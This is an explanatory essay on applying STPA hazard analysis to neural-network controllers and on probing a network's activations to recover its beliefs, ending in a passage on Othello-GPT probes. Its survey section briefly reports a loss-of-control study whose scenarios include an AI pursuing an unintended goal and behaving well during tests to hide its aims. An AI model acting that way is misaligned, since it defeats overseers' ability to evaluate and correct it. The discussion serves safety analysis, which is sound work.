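# Recovering a neural network's process model by probing its internal world representations

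## What a process model is, and how hazard analysis uses it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that searches a design for ways it could cause harm. STPA treats an accident as the failure of a controller, such as a pilot, a thermostat or a flight computer, to keep a process within safe limits. Every controller acts on a process model, its set of beliefs about the process it controls. A controller that is working properly can still issue a dangerous command if those beliefs are wrong.

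An engineer can often find the process model in conventional software by reading the program. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no written process model to read. However, machine-learning researchers can decode some of what its internal numbers represent, using small classifiers called probes. Whether probes could recover a network's process model well enough to show where it is wrong depends first on what a process model is, which safety engineers have defined in fair detail.

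### The control loop and the four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA. Analysts using older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, look for components that might break and for chains of breakages that end in a loss. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argued that this misses a growing class of accidents in which every component meets its specification but the interactions between components cause a loss. Many of these accidents involve software, which doesn't wear out but can carry out an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances.

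STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) place a process model and a control algorithm inside the controller. The algorithm chooses actions based on the process model. Engineers describe human controllers the same way, but call the process model a mental model and the control algorithm operating procedures or decision-making.

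An analysis has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control loops, with higher controllers above lower ones. Third, they ask when it would be unsafe for a controller to omit each control action, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each case they find is called an unsafe control action. Fourth, they work out why the controller might behave that way, and these explanations are called loss scenarios.

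The third step requires each unsafe control action to state the context that makes the command dangerous, and that context must be the true state of the world. Leveson and Thomas accept an entry in which an aircraft's automatic brake controller brakes during a normal takeoff. They reject the version in which it brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing, since that belief is a possible cause of the action and belongs in the fourth step. The method therefore records the true state and the believed state separately, and a process-model flaw is a disagreement between the two.

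### What the model contains

In control theory, controlling a process requires a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Leveson says that any controller, human or automated, needs such a model, and that it must contain the same three things in either case: the current state of the process (the values of its variables), the ways the process can change state, and the required relationships among the variables, which she also calls the control laws.

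A thermostat's process model is close to the smallest possible, containing the current temperature, the setpoint, and perhaps a few laws about how temperature changes. Sensor readings update the modelled temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on when that temperature is below the setpoint and off when it reaches the setpoint. Because the thermostat relies on the modelled temperature, it will keep heating a hot room if its sensor sticks while the heating is on. At the other extreme, the process model for air traffic control has many state variables and transitions.

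For practical work, Leveson and Thomas extend the list to beliefs about previous states, predicted future states, the capabilities and dynamic behaviour of the process, the condition of sensors and actuators, and the actions of other controllers. Operating modes matter too. When ice blocked a pressure probe on Air France flight 447, the autopilot shut itself off while the fly-by-wire system kept running in a mode that no longer provided stall protection. A crew in that position needs correct beliefs about both the automation and the aircraft.

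When people design a controller, they leave a written record of these beliefs. The engineer starts from one of the controller's responsibilities, works out what information the controller needs to carry it out, and then picks feedback that could provide that information. Leveson and Thomas do this for an airliner's brake system control unit, a computer that brakes automatically after landing and pulses the brakes in a skid.

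| Responsibility | What the process model must hold | Feedback that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew asks | The crew has requested braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| Brake automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the takeoff | Weight on wheels, throttle lever angle |

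Nobody writes down a process model for a neural network that learned to brake from examples. Training may or may not have produced something that does the same job, and safety analysts have no written model to consult.

### How a controller comes to act unsafely

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. The controller may physically fail, for instance by losing power. Its control algorithm may be inadequate because of poor design, poor implementation, or a failure to update it as the system around it changed. Another controller may send it an unsafe command. Finally, the controller's process model may be inadequate.

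They do not let the analyst stop at "flawed process model", since that phrase gives a designer nothing to fix. The analyst has to trace the flaw back along one of four routes:

- The controller receives wrong feedback, say from a failed sensor.
- The controller receives correct feedback and misreads or ignores it. On the first Ariane 5 flight, Leveson recounts, the attitude control system took an error message from the inertial reference system for data and sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.
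- Feedback arrives late or never arrives. The danger grows if the controller fills the gap with a default value. An airborne collision-avoidance system called TCAS starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground, and pilots can reboot it in the air.
- The necessary feedback does not exist, because nobody designed it in. The cockpit displays of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, left out waypoints behind the aircraft, and the crew was searching for one that it had already passed.

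A process model can also become wrong without any sensor input, when the controller assumes that its command was carried out. For example, a flight computer might command the elevator to move and update its model as though the elevator had moved. If the actuator jams and the computer gets no feedback, the model is wrong. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a flaw in the control algorithm in one chapter and as faulty updating of the process model in an appendix, where they also count updating as part of the algorithm. Their scheme therefore doesn't clearly separate choosing an action from updating the model.

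A later version draws that line. Practitioners had complained that the fourth step felt ad hoc, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, answered with a generic model of a controller that has six places to look for an explanation:

- responsibilities, the ends that the controller has to serve, which a designer may fix in advance, a supervisor may set in real time, or the controller may develop for itself;
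- interpretation, which turns inputs into updates of the process model;
- the process model itself;
- decision-making, the control algorithm in the narrow sense;
- the controller's own current state, such as a fault-handling mode;
- other inputs, including commands and feedback that contradict the input under study.

The same bad command can come from any of the six. A computer that cuts an engine at the wrong moment may have misread a good signal, kept a default belief from startup, applied a bad rule to a correct belief, or acted on a conflicting input. Thomas breaks interpretation down further by listing how a belief update can fail. It may never happen, be wrong, come too early or too late, stop too soon, or continue too long. He takes these faults from the four headings that STPA applies to control actions, so analysts can check belief updates the same way they check commands.

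He also classifies loss scenarios by where in the loop the failure occurs. In class 1, an input correctly shows the dangerous context, but the controller gives the unsafe command anyway. In class 2, the dangerous context exists, but the feedback does not adequately show it. The controller behaves safely in the other two classes. In class 3, the process receives the unsafe command anyway, and in class 4, it acts as if it had.

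A class 1 scenario assumes only that one named input to the controller was correct. The other inputs may have conflicted with it or signalled an emergency that overrode it. The analysis stops at the controller's boundary, once the analyst knows which input would trigger the command; class 2 covers where that input came from. Looking inside a neural network is therefore more useful in class 1 scenarios, where the explanation lies inside the controller. In a class 2 scenario, the network may have formed exactly the belief that its inputs warranted, in which case the sensors need fixing.

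### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, used descent engines that its software had to shut off as soon as the craft touched the surface. Very sensitive sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, the jolt set off the sensors. By Thomas's account, every part met its specification: the vibration stayed within the design limits, the sensors sent a momentary signal as required, and the computer shut the engines down as specified. But the software's process model was wrong, because it represented the lander as being on the ground when, according to Leveson and Thomas, it was still 40 metres up. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

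Engineers expected the false signal from the legs, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may be because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor.

Thomas applies both classes to this case. The class 2 statement is that the lander is in the air and the touchdown feedback does not indicate this. He then supposes that no sensor failed, which means the sensors reported "touchdown" because vibration exceeded the threshold. The spacecraft's engineers can then ask what could shake the footpads that hard in mid-air. Leg deployment could, and so could the parachute opening. To prevent the error, the engineers could disregard touchdown signals before a certain point in the descent, filter out very short ones, or detect touchdown by something other than vibration.

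In the class 1 statement, the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller cuts the engines anyway. This prompts the analyst to look for a rule that forbids such a cutoff. Thomas reports that the real software did not require an active landing indication before thruster cutoff, and he says the omission contributed to the crash. The safety assessment, which relied on methods that look for failures, overlooked it. With the rule in place, a momentary false signal would have done no harm once it had passed. The false reading and the missing check for stale readings both help explain the crash, and fixing either might have saved the lander.

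### A brake controller that takes a skid for a stop

The second example returns to the brake system control unit. In this unsafe control action, the unit is armed and the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing, but the unit sends no brake command. Leveson and Thomas ask which belief would lead a controller to do that. One candidate is that the aircraft has already stopped. The unit could believe this because wheel-speed signals may momentarily reach zero during anti-skid operation while the aircraft is still moving.

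They classify the case as correct feedback that the controller interprets incorrectly. The sensor measured wheel speed correctly, but the controller assumed that zero wheel speed means zero ground speed, which holds for a wheel that rolls freely but not for one that skids. This wrong belief about how the two speeds are related led to the wrong belief about the current state. An analyst who could read only the controller's beliefs about the current state would find the error but not its cause.

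The classification is debatable. Leveson and Thomas, in discussing inadequate feedback, mention zero wheel speed from locked wheels as a sensor report that is correct but misleading. Under the 2024 scheme, the class depends on what other feedback the controller was receiving. If an inertial unit reported motion and the controller disregarded it, the controller could have avoided the false belief, and the scenario is class 1. If wheel speed was the only evidence, the feedback did not adequately show that the aircraft was moving, and the scenario is class 2.

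Leveson and Thomas note that the command would also be missing if the controller believed the aircraft was still in flight. It would believe this if it received no touchdown indication, which they say could happen if the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway, filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, or a crosswind landing produces conflicting air and ground indications. An observer on the runway would see the aircraft fail to brake in either case and could not tell from that which belief was responsible, but the two beliefs require different repairs.

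### How little "belief" means here

Talk of what a brake controller believes can suggest a mind. The engineering usage presupposes none, as the thermostat already shows, and Leveson and Thomas push it further in a footnote about PID controllers. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard device for holding a quantity such as speed or pressure at a target. It computes its command from the error *e*, the gap between target and measurement:

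$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The command *u* responds to the present error, the accumulated error, and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the constant gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ to set the weight of each response. The formula doesn't describe the process, but gains that steady one process will make another oscillate, so choosing gains means assuming something about how the process responds. Leveson and Thomas say that these terms represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process, and they count bad tuning as a process-model flaw.

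A belief in this sense is any feature of a controller that represents a fact about the process and affects the controller's commands. Leveson applies the idea to the loss of a Milstar satellite, whose launcher received its attitude-control data from a computer tape containing a typing error. She treats the data on the tape as essentially part of the software's process model, so by this definition the mistyped constant was a false belief.

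Even a simple process model can be stored in very different ways. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software may hold its process model in variables that the algorithm uses to make decisions, which an engineer can print out. The 2011 book also allows for a model embedded in the control logic. PID gains are an example. An engineer has to infer the assumption in them by working out what kind of process they would suit, and could not read a state such as "the aircraft is on the ground" from a gain. A neural network might hold explicit, changeable records of the state of its process, only built-in assumptions like the gains, or some of each. Recovering its process model includes finding out which, and STPA's vocabulary is compatible with all three.

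### What supports the claim that wrong beliefs cause accidents

Leveson claims that accidents, particularly those arising from interactions among components, "most often result from inconsistencies" between the controllers' models and the actual process state. She supports this with examples. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* gave the order to leave the mooring thinking the doors were closed. The pilots near Cali thought the letter R denoted a particular radio beacon. Software has raised an aircraft's landing gear while the plane was on the ground. Leveson's discussion includes no tally of accidents by cause. She does quote one count, from a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where two controllers shared an area of work, but that figure concerns coordination and does not measure false beliefs.

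Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, adds aviation cases and warns that each accident had many factors. In 2008, a Learjet 60 burst a tyre on its takeoff run, and the crew rejected the takeoff. The explosion had damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer's model wrongly showed the aircraft in flight. The computer ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust. On American Airlines flight 191, an engine tore away on takeoff and the slats on the left wing retracted, which raised that wing's stall speed from 124 to 159 knots. The pilot slowed to 153 knots, as the standard procedure for a lost engine prescribed. A cockpit indication still showed the slats extended, and the warning light that should have contradicted it had been powered by the missing engine. The pilot was therefore relying on a relationship between speed and lift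 that had been true moments earlier but no longer held. The aircraft rolled and crashed, killing all 271 people on board.

According to Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, the operators raised the heat because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly. They also thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. Everyone involved, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

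In the 2026 paper, Leveson also claims more generally that most software-related losses today result from requirements errors, citing her own book and a 1992 study by Lutz. By requirements errors she means wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the controlled system or the software should operate, and states or conditions that the software does not handle. These errors overlap heavily with process-model flaws, but her claim is about what developers failed to specify. A controller's process model can be wrong without a requirements error, for example when a sensor breaks.

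The cases are strong evidence that the pattern is real and recurs across aviation, shipping, spaceflight and chemical processing, but they cannot establish that it is what happens "most often". The people who chose them already found the framework useful. The framework also makes it easy to attribute nearly any wrong action to a wrong belief, because analysts commonly infer the belief from the action. Separate evidence of what the controller believed would remove that circularity. Investigators can get it from people by asking them, and Leveson complains that the Moerdijk investigation missed the chance to ask designers and controllers why they decided as they did. The evidence would have to come from inside the network if the controller were a neural network.

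### Neural networks, activations and probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

$$h_{l+1} = f(W_l\,h_l + b_l)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input, such as a set of sensor readings, and the last layer's output is the command, such as a brake pressure. The numbers in $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the network's weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs on a large set of examples are good, and in most deployed systems they then stay fixed. The numbers in the intermediate lists $h_l$ are the activations, which the network computes again for each input. Modern designs have more complex layers, many of which combine information from different points in a sequence, but they keep this division between fixed weights and changing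 activations.

The division between activations and weights roughly matches the contents of a process model. If a network represents the current state of its process, that representation has to change as the process changes, so an analyst should look for it in the activations. Assumptions about how the process behaves are more like PID gains. They are in the weights, and they show up in what the network does with its activations. Neither is labeled. A layer may have thousands of activations, and there need not be a single one that corresponds to touchdown or to forward motion.

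A probe is a small classifier that supplies a label. Suppose the brake controller is a neural network. The analyst runs it through many simulated landings, records the activations *h* of one layer at each moment, and notes whether the simulated aircraft was moving. The simplest kind of probe then fits a list of weights *v* and an offset *c* so that

$$P(\text{moving} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}$$

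comes out near 1 when the aircraft was moving and near 0 when it was not. The network itself stays as it was. The analyst checks the probe on landings that played no part in fitting it; board games have served as a test bed for this kind of work, because there the true state is always known. Now let the network withhold the brakes halfway down a runway. The analyst applies the probe to the activations from that moment and obtains a decoded state. If it reads "stopped" while the simulator has the aircraft rolling at speed, the analyst has a candidate for the false belief behind the missing command. It remains a candidate, since the probe may have misread the activations, and the network may carry the information without acting on it.

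## How safety analysts handle neural network controllers today

Analysts who apply STPA to a neural network usually leave its process-model box empty. Some assume that the network might issue any command and analyse the limits around it. Others test the network under many conditions and look for patterns in the failures. Neither approach requires decoding activations, so probing is worth the extra work only if it answers design questions that these methods cannot.

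### Two treatments of a controller's beliefs

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) presents two analyses that treat the controller's beliefs in opposite ways. Ryan Bowers works for the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas developed the six-part controller model.

The analysts' example is a drone such as the X-47B, which can land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The unsafe control action is a waveoff, or aborted landing, when fuel is too low. The analysts write down a belief that would produce it (that the crosswind is too strong for a landing), the decision rule (to abort at once in a strong crosswind), and the source of the belief. The aircraft has no crosswind measurement from the landing site, so its software assumes that the crosswind there matches the sideslip (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air)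 that it senses at altitude.

They then do the same for the remote operator, who could order a forced landing but does not. The operator expects the aircraft to land because of a report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable, and because the aircraft's feedback doesn't include crosswind. If the operator requests the landing again, the aircraft will abort again.

Each flaw this exposes is fixable. Designers left out the crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant. The software aborts without warning, before it reaches a lower altitude where it could measure again. It also prioritizes crosswind over fuel.

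The other analysis covers a real aircraft, the XQ-58A, a drone in the US military's largest size class. Neural networks flew it in July 2023. Engineers had trained these networks, called agents, in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The agents received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about outside objects. They issued commands for throttle, roll rate and load factor, the g-force along the aircraft's vertical axis. A separate programme had built the aircraft.

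Here the analysts wrote down no beliefs for the controller. They took the agents as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections around them could handle every situation. The aircraft's computer clipped commands to a permitted range and disabled the agent outside set speeds and altitudes. The agent had a similar cutoff of its own, and the remote pilot could disable it at any moment. The analysis produced three findings:

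- The command limiters could not block an unsafe combination of commands that were each within range. They also kept no history, so an agent could have moved the controls back and forth in growing oscillations.
- Testers could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft disabled the agent. To test the cutoff, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control.

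All three are practical, and the analysts reached them without knowing what the networks had learned. The missing status indication could even lead to a process-model flaw, although in the pilot's model rather than the network's. But the analysis doesn't explain why an agent would issue a dangerous command, so it doesn't show the people who trained the agent what to change. Bowers and Thomas had limited it to flight-test operations. They report that some problems needed makeshift fixes because the design was already settled, and they recommend applying STPA during design. The reason for a bad command matters much more at that stage, because engineers can still change the sensors, the reward or the training.

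### A limit that takes account of the aircraft's state

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a planned flight test with a more capable limit than clipping. A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A separate program would check each of the network's commands and change it where necessary to prevent a collision or a departure from the test range.

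The engineers first have to define the safe states. They do this with functions $h_i(x)$ of the aircraft's state *x*, each of which is zero or more when its condition holds. A simple minimum distance will not do, because a wingman at that distance may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. The functions therefore have to exclude any state from which no available command could prevent a later violation. The program then chooses the command closest to the one the network wanted, $u_{\text{des}}$, that meets every constraint:

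$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot{h}_i$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes under command *u*, and α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The constraint allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the boundary but not at all at the boundary. Because it applies to the whole command in the current state, the program can reject a dangerous combination that separate clipping would let through.

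This program works without an explanation of why the network chose a command, but it has its own process model, which its designers can read and check. The model combines an estimate of where both aircraft are with equations for how they move. Hobbs and colleagues list GPS dropout and loss of sensing among the conditions that could bring the aircraft too close together. If the program and the network use the same bad position estimate, the program may approve a command that leads to a collision.

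### Testing in place of analysis

A limit imposed from outside the network does not tell engineers how to improve it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) try to learn how to improve the network through experiments. They argue that to apply ordinary STPA to a learned controller, an analyst would have to consider every combination of state and action at once, which is intractable when both are continuous.

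Their method divides the mission into phases instead of using the usual diagram of the control structure. Engineers train the agent on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately. They add disturbances such as sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings, slow actuators and wind, and search the resulting flights for patterns. They use the failures to limit where the agent may operate and to change its training, and can then repeat the cycle.

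The demonstration uses a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. It carries GPS, motion sensors and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Under the requirements, it must fly no faster than 15 metres per second and stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The researchers trained the agent for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of an obstacle and must reach a target on the other.

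| Wind speed | Successful flights past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded 90 percent of the time with a cluster of three trees and no wind. With a single tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone still passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence for this is weak. Each test for which they describe the flight paths had 20 flights, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as nearly 14 percent. The agent also broke its separation rule in the easiest condition. The evidence that the agent succeeds less often as the wind rises is much clearer, and engineers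 can use it to see where the agent needs work.

They attribute most of the failures to avoidance actions that were too weak or too strong. This describes what the drone did, which could have several causes. The network may have misestimated the drone's distance from the tree (in STPA's terms, a wrong belief about the current state). It may have represented the distance correctly but predicted that the drone would respond as it would in still air (a wrong belief about how the process changes). It may have represented both correctly but cut the corner because its reward had favoured short routes (a poor control algorithm). Or the motors may have lacked the thrust to hold a course (a physical limit outside the controller).

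The researchers chose to add training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they report no results for the retrained agent. Their choice is reasonable even without a diagnosis, because more practice in wind would plausibly help with several of these causes. They acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures, and that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited. Their general procedure includes a step for interpretability techniques, which aim to explain a network's decisions, but they relied on the flight paths in the drone demonstration.

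### Frameworks that keep the box

Other researchers have tried to extend STPA's diagrams to cover the network itself. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning parts, none of which diagrammed anything smaller than a whole component. It introduces a method called DeepSTPA, which adds the network's individual layers and the stages of development, such as reward design.

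The DeepSTPA paper demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action. An ordinary analysis could record that the brake controller gives the wrong signal. DeepSTPA adds two possible causes inside the network. A convolutional layer, which scans an image through a moving window, might lose detail because the window is too large, or the network might estimate the value of an action wrongly.

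These causes describe the network's construction and arithmetic but don't identify what it has represented wrongly about the road. An estimate of future reward combines the car's sensor data, how the scene will develop and what the designers chose to reward, so an error in it could come from any of these. The proposed remedies are similarly general, including more varied training data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones. Analysing a network layer by layer is therefore different from looking for its process model. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial" at finding hazards, but these are their own ratings, based on the wider range of control actions in their diagram.

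In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) present PHASE, a framework that does mention beliefs. They developed it by applying STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning agent that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They describe a reinforcement-learning agent's "map of the environment" as its process model and its reward model as its control algorithm. They suggest that analysts record changes in a network's internal representations as changes in its process model.

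The framework names the contents of the box but has no procedure for finding out what they are. An agent can learn which doses earn a reward without keeping a separate representation of the patient's body, so an analyst can't assume that one exists. The people who worked on the three systems told the researchers that they could see little of what their models had learned internally and had little control over it. This is one reason PHASE draws its boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model.

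Rismani and colleagues trace a baby's misdiagnosis after a sepsis alert. They record an incorrect process model, or false belief, if the clinician misunderstood the alert. If the sepsis model was badly trained, they record an inadequate control algorithm, or bad rule, even though that model may have misjudged the baby's condition.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) examines how people could lose control of advanced AI systems. It defines an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding of the controlled process, acquired through training. But its analysis covers only human controllers who oversee a system containing an AI.

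All six of their process-model scenarios are therefore mistakes that people make about an AI. In two, the overseers are wrong about which goal it is pursuing, either because the reward differed from what they intended or because training produced some other goal. In another, the AI behaves well during tests to hide its aims. In the other three, the overseers underestimate the AI's capabilities, overestimate them, or fail to notice that conditions now differ from those in training. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) also treat the AI as the controlled process when they analyse coding agents inside an AI company.

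The choice suits a study of human oversight, and Barrett and colleagues state that automated AI controllers are outside their scope. They also say that direct examination of a network's internal workings belongs more in development than in operation. That makes sense for a designer who can repeat a test, but an accident investigator may need to know what a controller represented at one moment during operation.

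### When the design leaves beliefs readable

Some systems that use neural networks have a process model that engineers can read, because the network supplies only part of the controller. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses a warehouse robot built this way at Amazon Robotics. A perception module, which includes a neural network, combines camera and lidar readings into a "world state". Separate planning and motion-control software then uses that state to choose a route and speed.

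Because one module passes the world state to another, Negri can treat an update to it as a control action and ask when it would be unsafe. The module might send the update too late, or assign high confidence to an object it has misclassified. The causes in his scenarios include another robot blocking the lidar for 67 milliseconds while a person steps into the hidden area, workers wearing yellow vests of a kind that the training data did not cover, and a change in lighting that reduces accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months.

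One resulting requirement is that the robot's estimated position stay within 0.2 metres of its true position, which engineers can test by comparing two recorded numbers. Negri proposes a supervisor that would monitor such errors and slow or stop the robot. The supervisor is still in development, so its performance figures are targets. The perception network's internal workings also remain unknown. The analysis can show that the network failed to recognise a person in a yellow vest, but not which features of the image caused the failure.

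In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. Investigators could see from the car's logs how the system had classified her from moment to moment.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. A one-second delay, which the designers had added to avoid sudden reactions to false alarms, then held back braking.

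With that record, investigators could separate several faults that contributed to the late response. The misclassification was an error in the system's model of the current state. Discarding her earlier path was a fault in how the system updated that model. The designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the system's model of how people behave was incomplete. The delay before braking was a fault in the control algorithm. Improving the classifier alone would not have fixed the other faults.

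The log explained only part of the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's management of safety. But investigators could use the log to establish the software's process model, without having to infer it from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

If a single network had turned the sensor readings directly into steering and braking, investigators would have had the readings and the commands. They could have replayed the scene with changes, such as removing the bicycle, to find out which ones made the car brake sooner. But they would have had no record showing that the system took a pedestrian for a vehicle. They would have had to decode that from the network's activations, if the network represented it at all.

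### Which design questions the black-box approach leaves open

Black-box analysis works best when a safe response exists regardless of how the network represents the world. On the XQ-58A, an automatic manoeuvre could bring the aircraft to zero roll and zero pitch, hold its current speed and hand control to the remote pilot. Engineers can specify and test that manoeuvre without understanding the agent, and keep it when they retrain the agent. It also does not depend on reading the activations correctly. Recovering the network's world representation would add little to this protection, and it would be a mistake to weaken it because a probe gave reassuring readings.

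The carrier landing is harder because neither command is safe in every case. The aircraft may run out of fuel if it aborts, and it may crash if the operator forces it to land and the crosswind really is strong. The right override depends on whether the controller's belief about the wind is true. A better wind measurement would help the operator choose, but the designers still would not know whether the controller had misjudged the wind or had judged it correctly and given too little weight to fuel.

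Designers face the same difficulty with the drone. The tests show that it fails in strong wind and sometimes near a cluster of trees, but not whether one error explains both. If the drone scored higher after retraining, the score would not show whether the network had learned how wind moves the drone or had only learned to give those trees more room, which might not help in a different forest. Engineers could run more tests to find out, but they would have to guess which new conditions would expose the difference.

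A probe that decoded the drone's distance from the tree could help narrow down the cause of a collision. If the decoded distance was wrong just before the collision, the engineers would have reason to examine the sensors or the part of the network that interprets them. If it was right, they would examine the network's prediction of the wind, or the reward. Fitting and checking such a probe is worthwhile only when the result could change the repair. If the engineers would add wind to the training regardless, they would do better to spend the money on more test flights.

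## Reading a game board out of a network's activations

An engineer who wants to read a drone's distance from a tree out of its network needs to know how often such readings are right. Researchers can measure this with board games, because a short program can compute the exact position from the moves so far, and they can use it to mark each decoded state as correct or incorrect. Board games also involve no sensors that could fail, so if a network trained on a game represents a square wrongly, the error arose inside the network and not in its feedback.

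*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason. The researchers trained language models (networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence) on written records of games, then used simple prompts to test how well the models tracked the pieces. This kind of test still requires inferring a belief from behaviour, the same step that makes many accident analyses circular. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined the activations instead, using a simpler game.

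### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on any square.

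Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary is 60 moves, one for each square outside the centre. It has eight layers, and each layer represents each point in the game with 512 activations. The researchers did not give it the rules, the layout of the board or the fact that discs have colours. They trained it to predict the next move, not to win, so it is a predictor and not a controller. Still, knowing the current position and the rules by which positions change, which are the two main parts of a process model, would help it predict legal moves.

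The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random, and another on about 110,000 championship games between human players. They checked how often the network's top prediction was an illegal move in games it had not seen. The rate was 0.01 percent after synthetic training and 5.17 percent after championship training. An untrained network with random weights predicted an illegal move 93.29 percent of the time.

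Memorisation can't explain the low rate of illegal predictions. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time. But it could have predicted legal moves by learning a very long list of correlations between moves, without representing a board at all.

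### Fitting and testing a probe

To look for a board, the researchers followed the same procedure as in the brake-controller example. They saved the activations of one layer after every move, used an ordinary Othello program to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and fitted a classifier for each square. They then counted how many squares the classifiers got right in other positions, and repeated all this for every layer. The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which extends the two-way probe for "moving" or "stopped" to three labels. It has a list of 512 weights $w_{s,c}$ for each square *s* and label *c*, and it turns the activations *h* into probabilities:

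$$P(\text{square } s \text{ is } c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_{s,c}\cdot h}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{s,c'}\cdot h}}$$

The sum runs over the three labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. Each list of weights defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe gives a label a high score when the activations point in that direction. Each of the 64 squares has three labels, so the whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

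A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of activations, so it can't apply a rule such as "this number means black, unless that number is negative". To capture such rules, Li and colleagues also fitted a non-linear probe, which is a small neural network. It computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then applies a second set of weights to score the labels.

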